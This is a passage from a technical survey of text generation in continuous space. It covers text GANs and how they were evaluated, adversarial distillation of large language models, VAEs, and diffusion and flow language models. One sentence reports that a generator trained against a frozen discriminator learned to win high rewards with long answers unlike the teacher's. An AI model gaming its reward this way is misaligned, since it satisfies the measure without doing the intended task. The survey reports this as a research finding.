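6. To read the result, apply nearest-word projection by cosine similarity.

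The generator does not compute a probability for each word, which saves memory and lets it use a vocabulary of any size. Budhkar and colleagues also hoped that a slightly inaccurate vector would still map to a synonym.

In one experiment, the cosine between generated vectors and their nearest words rose over about 300 passes through a set of simple English sentences. At the first position, where every sentence has the same start marker, it reached about 1 almost immediately. It rose more gradually at the other positions, and least for the last of the seven words. The discriminator probably caused this rise, since distance from a real word vector is an easy way to recognise generated text. The cosine started above zero because, with 3,122 words in only 64 dimensions, even a random direction has a cosine of about 0.4 with its nearest word.

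A high cosine similarity does not make the sentence sensible. GAN2vec generated "i dropped my camera" but also "i would n't sunburn you". Training does not evaluate the words produced in step 6, because the discriminator receives only the vectors.

Budhkar and colleagues scored their Chinese poems with BLEU-2, which here measures how many pairs of neighbouring tokens in the generated text also occur in a reference text:

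| Test BLEU-2 | Five-character lines | Seven-character lines |
|---|---|---|
| GAN2vec, original loss | 22.5% | 10.2% |
| GAN2vec, Wasserstein loss | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| Published by Rajeswar and colleagues | 87.8% | 65.6% |

They could not replicate the figures in the last row. They point out that the training and test poems share few character pairs, and that a survey of text GANs had also called the method unreliable after its reimplementation kept producing the same few outputs. The published 87.8 per cent is also higher than the 74.6 per cent that Yu and colleagues measured for real poems, though the two teams may have divided the poems differently. GAN2vec's own scores are still low. On photo captions it reached a test BLEU-2 of 55 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for an ordinary language model and 75 per cent for SeqGAN. Its captions repeated one another less, but some of that variety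 may come from errors.

### Comparisons with ordinary language models

BLEU gives a perfect score to a generator that outputs the same good sentence every time. Three evaluations from 2018 used broader measures and compared text GANs with carefully tuned language models.

In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) trained models on 600,000 short sentences. They tried 100 settings for each model, retrained the best one seven times, and had people rate 200 sentences per model from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity. They also measured a Fréchet distance, which is lower when the distributions of sentence vectors in generated and real text are more alike.

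| Model | Discriminator receives | Human rating | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | – | 4.27 | – |
| Ordinary language model | – | 3.37 | 0.273 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | tokens | 3.49 | 0.316 |
| SeqGAN, sampled completions | tokens | 2.78 | 0.348 |
| Recurrent generator | mixtures | 1.40 | 1.464 |
| Convolutional generator | mixtures | 1.88 | 1.81 |

The simplest SeqGAN variant roughly matched the language model in the human ratings but did worse on the Fréchet distance, which also reflects variety. Sampled completions did not help here. The two generators that output mixtures did much worse. One of them produced "the children is at a red man man white whiteing", yet its BLEU score of 0.197 was almost the same as the language model's 0.204. BLEU scores are therefore poor evidence for any of the earlier successes.

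The search for good settings also favoured very low learning rates for the generator. The GAN with the best Fréchet distance was the one whose adversarial training changed the pretrained generator least.

In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) found a way to apply the standard language-model test to GANs. They fed the generator real text, sampled its next character 2,000 times, and estimated its probabilities from the frequencies. The score is the average −log₂ of the probability given to the correct character, measured in bits on Wikipedia text. The best language models scored 1.19 to 1.40, and giving each of the 27 characters equal probability would score 4.75.

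SeqGAN scored 1.95 after its ordinary pretraining and 2.08 after adversarial training, so the adversarial stage made it worse. A GAN that passed on mixtures of characters, without pretraining, scored 3.31, which is about the uncertainty of an even choice among ten characters. The test is somewhat unfair to GANs because the generator is always given real text, which removes the exposure bias that GANs were supposed to fix. But if adversarial training had improved the generator's model of the language, one would still expect some gain.

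Lowering a language model's sampling temperature makes it favour likely words, so its text becomes better formed but less varied. A GAN may seem to write better only because training has pushed it towards the same few safe sentences. To account for this, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, sampled each model at many temperatures and compared quality at equal levels of variety.

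On the artificial language that Yu and colleagues introduced, where lower scores are better, an ordinary model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, worse than SeqGAN's 8.74. At temperature 0.4 it scored 5.50, better than every published GAN in the comparison. At 0.001 it scored 4.58 while writing almost the same sequence every time. SeqGAN's original advantage on this test could therefore have come from reduced variety alone.

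Caccia and colleagues also built their own GAN from the best published improvements and tried 300 settings for it, six times as many as for the language model. The language model still produced better text at every level of variety. On news text at temperature 0.8, for example, it had a five-word BLEU score of 0.32 and an overlap between its own sentences of 0.41. LeakGAN, a successor to SeqGAN that shares the discriminator's inner features with the generator, scored 0.27 and 0.51, so its text was both lower in quality and less varied. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) reached the same result with different measures.

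The variety of the GAN's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the problems of adversarially training a generator that has to choose tokens.

### How much the gap between words explains

Points that match no word cannot directly explain why SeqGAN failed to beat a language model, because SeqGAN's discriminator never receives such points. A better explanation combines the noisy reward, a discriminator that changes throughout training, and a generator that ends up producing only a few texts that reliably score well.

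The GANs that did use off-vocabulary points performed much worse, but the mixture generators in Semeniuta and colleagues' table had no pretraining as language models, whereas the SeqGAN variants did. Semeniuta and colleagues suggest that this accounts for the difference, since most of the token-based GANs hardly did better than chance without pretraining. Results on the artificial grammar are also evidence against blaming the points themselves. Every discriminator in that test received mixtures, yet changing the loss raised the share of valid sentences at length 11 from 0 to more than 96 per cent. The grammar has only 45 tokens, however, so this result may not carry over to English.

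The gaps between words still have a large indirect effect. An image generator can learn from random weights because the discriminator's gradient specifies how to change every pixel. SeqGAN forgoes that detailed gradient to keep its output valid, and receives a single number per finished text instead. Both this weak signal and the dependence on pretraining therefore result from the gaps between words. Most of the evidence fits this account better than the view that off-vocabulary points are harmful in themselves.

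A fairer experiment would give both kinds of generator the same pretraining and discriminator. It would also score each generated mixture before and after converting it to its most probable tokens. If the score fell sharply, the generator would have been exploiting points that match no word. None of the three evaluations includes this check.

### Adversarial training since 2025

Researchers are using adversarial losses for text again, mostly for a different purpose. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that recent work aims to improve robustness and alignment rather than to teach a model to write from scratch. The generator is now usually a large language model that already writes fluently.

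Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat when only its answers were available. The small model is the generator, and the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the small model's. Sampling tokens still blocks the gradient, so the method uses the discriminator's score as a reward, as SeqGAN did. It compares several of the small model's answers to the same prompt and reinforces only those that score above the group's average. In the toy example, this would stop a reward of 0.2 from reinforcing "green".

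With GPT-4o as the judge, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary training on the teacher's answers and 52.1 after adversarial training. The teacher scored 51.7. Adversarial training remains fragile. For a model with 7 billion parameters, skipping the generator's initial training on the teacher's answers lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's initial training lowered it to 49.0. *SODA* (2026) also describes this initial training as a requirement. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the generator learned within about 300 steps to earn high rewards with answers that were unlike the teacher's and up to 1,300 tokens long.

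A discriminator that keeps learning has the opposite problem, because the reward changes after every update. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the ideal discriminator's score for an answer is, apart from a constant for each prompt,

log (probability under the teacher / probability under the current generator)

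A discriminator trained only on the generator's latest answers can lose the ability to penalise a mistake that the generator briefly stops making. Ma and colleagues therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with older answers. This improved results by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once during training instead of six times.

The risk that a discriminator will rely on superficial clues has also survived. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, warn that one trained on raw text may focus on length or formatting, which can destabilise the generator. The one-hot vectors in Rajeswar and colleagues' work were an extreme case of such a clue. Damani and colleagues let the discriminator receive only selected features, such as a summary of a story's plot, and multiply its output by a separate check:

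reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

Accuracy at fixing bugs in computer programs rose from 50 to 65 per cent, and the repairs stayed about as small as human ones. Training on the check alone also raised accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs. Training on the discriminator's adversarial loss alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy.

Some recent systems are closer to the older text GANs. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which generates examples of toxic language as extra training data, still pretrains its generators by maximum likelihood. *RADAR* (2026) cites the high variance and instability of reward-trained text GANs as a reason to replace the numerical reward with written feedback from a fake-news detector, which, unlike a single number, can specify what is wrong with a text.

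Mixtures are also still in use. *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) passes gradients through Gumbel-softmax. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) uses mixtures in an image generator with a fixed set of visual tokens. It passes on the probability-weighted average of all the token vectors instead of a single token, which lets the discriminator's gradient reach the generator.

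Researchers have also returned to the original goal of turning random numbers into a whole text in one pass. In *One-Step Text Generation by Seq-Drifting*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a generator to do this with continuous token vectors, guided by what they call a drift field. Its samples of news text have a perplexity of 36, as measured with a separate language model. They report that the generator matches or beats methods that refine a text over many steps.

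## Text generators that work in a continuous space

A text generator can pass through off-vocabulary points while producing text if it is trained to turn them back into words. GAN2vec was not trained to do this because it relied on nearest-word projection to convert its output into words. Autoencoders, by contrast, represent a whole sentence as one vector and learn to write out the sentence from it, and diffusion models learn to recover words from word vectors mixed with noise.

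### From sentences to codes and back

An autoencoder has an encoder network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder network that reconstructs the sentence from the code. The decoder usually chooses one word at a time from a softmax over the vocabulary, so it produces real words from any code, but those words may not make a sensible sentence.

An ordinary autoencoder often can't turn a point between the codes of two sentences into a coherent sentence. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) encoded "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal", then decoded points on the straight line between the two codes. One of the results was "horses are to buy any animal". This kind of autoencoder only has to reproduce its training sentences, so it can scatter their codes and leave gaps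 that the decoder is never trained to handle.

Bowman and colleagues therefore adapted the variational autoencoder (VAE), which had already worked on images. Its encoder gives each sentence a bell-shaped cloud of codes, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ in each dimension. During training, the decoder has to reproduce the sentence from a random point in the cloud. Training maximises

average log-probability of the sentence given the code − KL

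The KL term measures how far the sentence's cloud differs from a standard cloud, which is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each dimension contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The penalty is 0 for a dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1. Narrowing σ to 0.1 raises it to 1.8, and also moving μ to 2 raises it to 3.8. Without this penalty, the encoder would shrink every cloud to a point and the VAE would become an ordinary autoencoder. The penalty keeps the clouds wide and close together, so they fill much more of the space. To generate a new sentence, the model draws a code from the standard cloud and decodes it.

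The paths between sentences became much smoother. One path led from "he was silent for a long moment" to "it was my turn" through "it was dark and cold", and every sentence along it was grammatical.

Part of that fluency comes from the decoder, which is a language model and can predict much of a sentence from the words it has already written. In most of Bowman and colleagues' early training runs, the encoder gave every sentence the standard cloud, which made the penalty zero and the code useless. To fix this, they gradually raised the weight of the penalty from 0 to 1 and hid some of the previous words from the decoder so that it had to use the code.

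Even then, the code added little on newspaper text. The VAE's average negative log-probability per sentence was at most 101, compared with 100 for an ordinary language model, and the KL term accounted for only 2 of the 101. When neither model received any previous words, the VAE did better, at 125 versus 135. But a decoder trained this way wrote text such as "i i hear some of of of".

### GANs that generate codes

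A GAN can also generate sentence codes, which are continuous. In the simplest version, a trained encoder turns real sentences into codes, the generator turns random numbers into codes, and the discriminator learns to tell the two sets apart. The decoder turns generated codes into text only after training. Zhao and colleagues' adversarially regularized autoencoder, published in 2018, uses the same setup but also adjusts the encoder through adversarial training.

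Generating sentence codes avoids both faults of word-level GANs. The gradient does not have to pass through a discrete choice of token, and the discriminator receives real and generated sentences in the same form, as codes. But it does not receive the decoded text. A generated code can lie close to real ones and still decode to a poor sentence if the decoder works badly in that region.

### Holes between the codes

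*Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models*, a 2018 work on VAEs for text, states that a VAE's space has no empty regions, so a code from anywhere in it decodes to a meaningful sentence. Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) argued in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* that the space can have empty regions, which they called holes. The decoder is trained only on codes from the regions around encoded training sentences, and nothing guarantees that these regions cover the whole space.

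A VAE trained on restaurant reviews encoded each one as an 80-dimensional vector. One dimension alone predicted whether a review was positive with about 75 per cent accuracy, while the others were near 50 per cent. Even so, changing this dimension did not reliably turn a complaint into praise for the same thing. Small changes usually left the sentiment as it was, and large ones changed the subject. A complaint about a pizza without toppings became praise for the service and food "in charlotte".

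Xu and colleagues then estimated how densely the training clouds covered the changed codes, and found that larger changes led to lower density. They also mapped which codes were connected through well-covered regions. The codes of an image VAE formed one connected region, whereas those of the text VAE formed many separate ones.

Their remedy was to restrict part of the code to weighted mixtures of a few learned vectors:

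μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_K e_K

The weights p are positive and add up to 1, and the vectors e are at right angles to each other. An extra training term encourages the codes to fill this region. The restricted model turned the same complaint into "the pizza is full of spicy and it 's delicious". The mixtures work here because the decoder was trained on them.

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, asked whether the holes are empty. They counted a code as part of a hole if a tiny step from it caused an unusually large change in the output. They tested five kinds of VAE on four datasets and collected 10,000 such codes for each combination. With the basic VAE trained on Yelp reviews, sentences from holes had an average perplexity of 428, compared with 386 for codes just outside the holes and 18,241 for a decoder with random weights. The decoder had therefore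 learned something about the holes, and its text there was only moderately worse than text from just outside them.

This does not fully refute Xu and colleagues, because the two teams looked for different things. Li, Peng and Lin looked for sudden changes in the output, which can occur even in well-covered regions. They searched small areas around training sentences and found such changes almost everywhere they searched. For example, neighbouring codes decoded to "a crowd smiles at people" and "an old man plays with his dogs". Some sudden changes are unavoidable, since a path from one sentence to another has to switch words somewhere. Models with denser holes also tended to produce worse text, though poor training could cause both.

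### Diffusion over word vectors

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and it generates by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many steps. The method had produced excellent images before Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, applied it to word vectors. Their model works as follows:

1. Embed. Replace each word with its vector, which has 16 numbers in a model of restaurant descriptions and 128 in a model of short stories.
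2. Add noise. Mix the clean vectors x₀ with random numbers ε to give x_t = √ᾱ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) × ε. Over 2,000 noise levels, ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.
3. Learn to remove it. Train a network to predict the clean vectors from the noisy ones at every level.
4. Generate. Start from pure noise, predict the clean vectors, add back slightly less noise than before, and repeat.
5. Round. At each position, use a softmax to pick the most probable word.

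Suppose the word "green" has the toy vector (2, 1), ᾱ is 0.64, and the noise is (−1, 0.5). The noisy vector is 0.8 × (2, 1) + 0.6 × (−1, 0.5) = (1.0, 1.1). By straight-line distance, the closest word is "the", at 0.78, followed by "red" at 0.90 and "green" at 1.00. Nearest-word projection would therefore choose "the" instead of "green". The network can do better because it receives the vectors at all positions and can use the rest of the sentence.

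Unlike BERT, a diffusion network trains almost entirely on vectors that match no word. The training text also supplies the right answer for every noisy vector, so the network gets a detailed gradient at each position without a discriminator or a reward.

### Rounding errors and their remedies

Ideally, the last denoising step would place each vector exactly on a word. Li and colleagues found that their first models failed to produce vectors that matched single words, which made rounding the vectors to words unreliable.

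Training on squared error naturally produces mixtures. If a noisy vector has a 60 per cent chance of having come from "green" and a 40 per cent chance of having come from "red", the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the 60/40 mixture of their vectors, (1.6, 1.4). The mixture is a sensible prediction while the noise is high, but it is not suitable as the final output.

Li and colleagues traced the problem to what the network had to predict. In the usual form of training, it predicts a slightly less noisy version of its input, and only the last few noise levels require a vector that matches a word. They changed the training so that the network predicts the clean vector at every level:

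loss = sum over noise levels of ‖f(x_t, t) − x₀‖²

Here f(x_t, t) is the network's prediction. With this loss, models quickly learned to aim at exact word vectors. Predicting the noise instead, as image models commonly do, worked for word vectors with few dimensions but failed for those with more.

The other remedy, clamping, applies during generation. Before adding noise back, the model replaces each predicted vector with its nearest word vector. For instance, the prediction (1.6, 1.4) becomes (2, 1), the vector for "green", and the next step starts from a noisy version of that vector. Because the model adds noise back each time, a later step can still change the word to "red". Li and colleagues found that clamping at every step did little harm, although clamping very early might lock in words too soon.

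### Why word vectors can collapse

Diffusion-LM learns its word vectors together with the denoising network, which worked better than using fixed vectors. But if joint training gives every word the same vector, the network can predict the clean vector perfectly without learning any language. In the toy vocabulary, all four words could move to (1, 1), and the squared error would fall to zero.

Diffusion-LM prevents word vectors from becoming identical by adding the rounding error to the loss, measured as −log of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct word. Identical vectors make the correct word impossible to identify, so this term pushes them apart. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses a similar term, the anchor loss.

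*Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (2022) describes the opposite problem, in which the word vectors grow without limit. Its network outputs a probability for every token, and training minimises the cross-entropy of the correct one. Moving the word vectors further apart lowers this loss, because the same amount of noise then makes it less likely that one word is mistaken for another. Doubling every vector in the toy table, for example, has the same effect as halving the noise. The paper prevents this growth by rescaling every word vector to a fixed length.

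### What the continuous path allowed

Diffusion-LM predicted text less well than an ordinary next-token model of the same size. Its perplexity was at most 9.8 on restaurant descriptions, compared with 5.9 for the ordinary model, and at most 48 on short stories, compared with 21. Diffusion-LM's figures are upper limits because nobody can compute the exact value for this kind of model. It also generated text about seven times more slowly, even after Li and colleagues cut the number of steps from 2,000 to 200.

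Its advantage was control. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a property, such as a particular sentence structure, from the noisy vectors. At each step of generation, they moved the vectors along the gradient of

λ × log P(vectors under the diffusion model) + log P(property given the vectors)

This resembles activation maximisation with a learned prior, which had worked well for images. The classifier's term pulls the vectors towards the property, while the diffusion model's term pulls them towards fluent text. Diffusion-LM scored 86 out of 100 for matching a given grammatical structure. FUDGE, which steers a next-token model with a classifier, scored 18, and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for the task scored 76.

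### Masked diffusion and the case against continuous noise

Most later diffusion models for text avoided off-vocabulary points. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that a masked diffusion model replaces randomly chosen tokens with a special mask token instead of adding numerical noise. To generate text, the model starts with only masks, predicts the tokens under them, keeps a few of the predictions and repeats. A related approach, uniform diffusion, replaces tokens with other random tokens.

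*Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an experimental comparison, gives three reasons to doubt methods that generate text in a continuous space. The path from noise to text may cross regions that match no meaningful token, rounding the final vectors to tokens adds errors, and a small change to a vector can greatly change its meaning.

The first objection applies to every continuous model, but it matters only if the network performs poorly in regions that match no word, and the network trains on those regions. Rounding the final vectors to words is a more practical concern. *CoDAR* (2026) points out that most models round each position separately. If the final vectors are compatible with both "New York" and "Los Angeles", separate choices could produce "New Angeles", even though each word is plausible on its own. CoDAR instead uses a decoder that chooses each token based on all the vectors and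 the tokens already chosen.

*ELF* (2026) describes a model that stays continuous until its last step, when it converts its vectors to tokens. How much this helps depends on how ambiguous the final vectors are. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) tested how difficult the conversion is. A single linear layer, which treats each position separately, chose the same token as ELF's own decoder 97.89 per cent of the time. Most small shifts to the vectors left the tokens unchanged, but a shift in at least one direction changed many of them. The linear layer's errors were concentrated on difficult tokens. It was wrong 23 per cent of the time where a simple lookup of the word vectors gave the wrong token, and 0.6 per cent of the time elsewhere.

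### LangFlow: putting the noise where it matters

Recent continuous models often use flows, which are closely related to diffusion but can follow a path without fresh noise at each step. In the simplest version, the path runs in a straight line from noise at time 0 to text at time 1. At time t, the network gives every token a probability, and the average of the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities, becomes the target. A step from time t to a later time t′ is

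new vector = old vector + (t′ − t) / (1 − t) × (target − old vector)

If the old vector is (1.0, 1.1) and the target is (1.6, 1.4), a step from 0.5 to 0.75 moves the vector halfway, to (1.3, 1.25). The target is the same kind of token mixture that gave poor results in reasoning and in GANs, but here the network has learned how to continue from such points, and the mixture narrows as the noise falls.

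Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LangFlow*, found that continuous models had been wasting most of their training. When they first spread training evenly over the path from noise to word vectors, as image models often do, the error was almost zero on the last 80 per cent of the path. The network could already identify the right words at time 0.2, where the noise has four times the weight of the word vectors.

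Slight noise rarely changes a vector's nearest word because words are sparse in the space. Random noise spreads over hundreds of dimensions, and only the part that points from one word towards another can make the two hard to tell apart. An image needs many low-noise steps to settle its fine detail, but a word has no such detail to settle once it is identified. Li and colleagues noticed that slight noise had little effect and started Diffusion-LM's noise at a higher level.

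Chen and colleagues therefore arranged the steps so that each revealed about the same amount of information about the text. This reduced the perplexity of the generated text, measured with GPT-2, from about 1,000 to 154. Adding self-conditioning, which gives the network its previous prediction as an extra input, reduced it further to 92.

### Comparing continuous, masked and next-token models

By late 2026, small continuous models had roughly caught up with masked ones, though this depends on the measure. Neither kind has matched next-token models when trained from scratch with the same compute. *ELF* still calls discrete diffusion, which includes masking, the dominant approach among diffusion language models.

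Chen and colleagues compared models with about 130 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Lower is better in both columns:

| Model | What it changes step by step | Perplexity on unseen real text | Perplexity of generated text under GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token model | – | 17.5 | 35.9 |
| MDLM | masked tokens | 23.2 | 104.9 |
| Duo | randomly replaced tokens | 25.2 | 77.7 |
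| LangFlow | word vectors | 24.6 or 33.3 | 36.5 |

The last column suggests that LangFlow writes as well as the next-token model and far better than the masked one, but bad text can also score well on this measure. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Open CDLM* with 512 real passages, which had a perplexity of 15.1. When they replaced them with 512 copies of one passage, the perplexity fell to 6.4. The usual variety score also improved, because it measures how varied the words are within each text and doesn't compare texts with each other.

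*Generative Frontiers* (2026) recommends running each model at many temperatures and comparing perplexity at equal variety, as Caccia and colleagues did for GANs. LangFlow should be compared this way, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its texts are less varied than those of some token-based models. A version of LangFlow that adds fresh noise at each step and samples at a temperature of 0.9 scored 23.8, better than the next-token model, but probably because its text was more predictable rather than better written.

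The perplexity figures on unseen text are upper limits for all three diffusion models, and LangFlow's depends on how it is calculated. It is 24.6 if the calculation ignores how a change in the vectors would alter the prediction that self-conditioning feeds back, and 33.3 if it includes this effect. Only the lower figure is close to MDLM's. By either calculation, LangFlow does far better than early continuous models. On a collection of single sentences, its limit was 30.0 or 45.3, compared with 118.6 for Diffusion-LM.

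Sudoku is a stricter test because every answer is either right or wrong. LangFlow solved 61 per cent of the hard puzzles, or 76 per cent with a fixed noise schedule, while Duo solved 52 per cent and MDLM 50 per cent. This is good evidence that a continuous model can satisfy many constraints at once, but little evidence of how well it writes prose.

*Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) measured how much more computation each kind of diffusion model needs to match a next-token model's error on real text. RePlaid, the continuous model, needed about 20 times as much, or about 27 times without self-conditioning. Masked diffusion needed 14 times as much, and uniform diffusion needed 22 times. The true gaps may be smaller, because the diffusion models' errors are upper limits. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive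 Language Models* (2026) also reports that an earlier estimate of 16 times for masked diffusion was much too high.

Researchers are also trying other continuous spaces. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) describes a flow over one-hot vectors, which cannot collapse because they are fixed. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) points out that one-hot vectors for large vocabularies need more than 100,000 numbers per token, and proposes moving shorter word vectors around the surface of a sphere instead. *TextLDM* (2026) returns to learned codes for text, generated by diffusion. Its largest version, with 768 million parameters, outperformed all the GPT-2 models in the comparison on some measures, though GPT-2 dates from 2019.

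### A large model that starts from a next-token model

In *Large Flow Language Models*, Chavan, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result so far. Instead of training from scratch, they converted pretrained Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters into a flow model called Lafa. Lafa writes blocks of 4 to 16 tokens from left to right, using a flow to produce all the tokens in a block together.

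Lafa was tested on following instructions, mathematics and coding. With blocks of four tokens and enough steps, the 7-billion-parameter flow model had a higher average accuracy than the same Qwen model fine-tuned on the same data as an ordinary next-token model. The 0.5-billion-parameter version averaged 38.0 per cent with 32 steps per block, against 38.6 per cent for the next-token model. That is eight steps per token, whereas a next-token model needs one. Much of Lafa's ability also comes from the original Qwen training, so these scores don't contradict the large computation gaps for models trained from scratch.

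Lafa can also write 2.54 times as fast as the next-token model at similar accuracy. In this mode, the flow drafts each block in a single step, and Lafa keeps only the tokens that agree with its own next-token predictions. The final text is the same as those predictions would have produced alone, so the speedup shows that the flow makes useful guesses but doesn't show that it writes equally well by itself.

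Chavan and colleagues tested which design choices mattered in the smaller model. Removing self-conditioning lowered the flow's accuracy from 38.1 to 32.3 per cent. Accuracy was 29.7 per cent when the model was trained only on the squared error of the predicted vectors, 35.8 per cent when cross-entropy on the tokens was added, and 38.0 per cent when the model was also trained on next-token prediction. The word vectors worked best when training could change their directions but not their lengths, which prevents the runaway growth that cross-entropy can cause. Leaving Qwen's vectors unchanged lowered accuracy to 34.4 per cent, so vectors that suit next-token prediction are not ideal for a flow.
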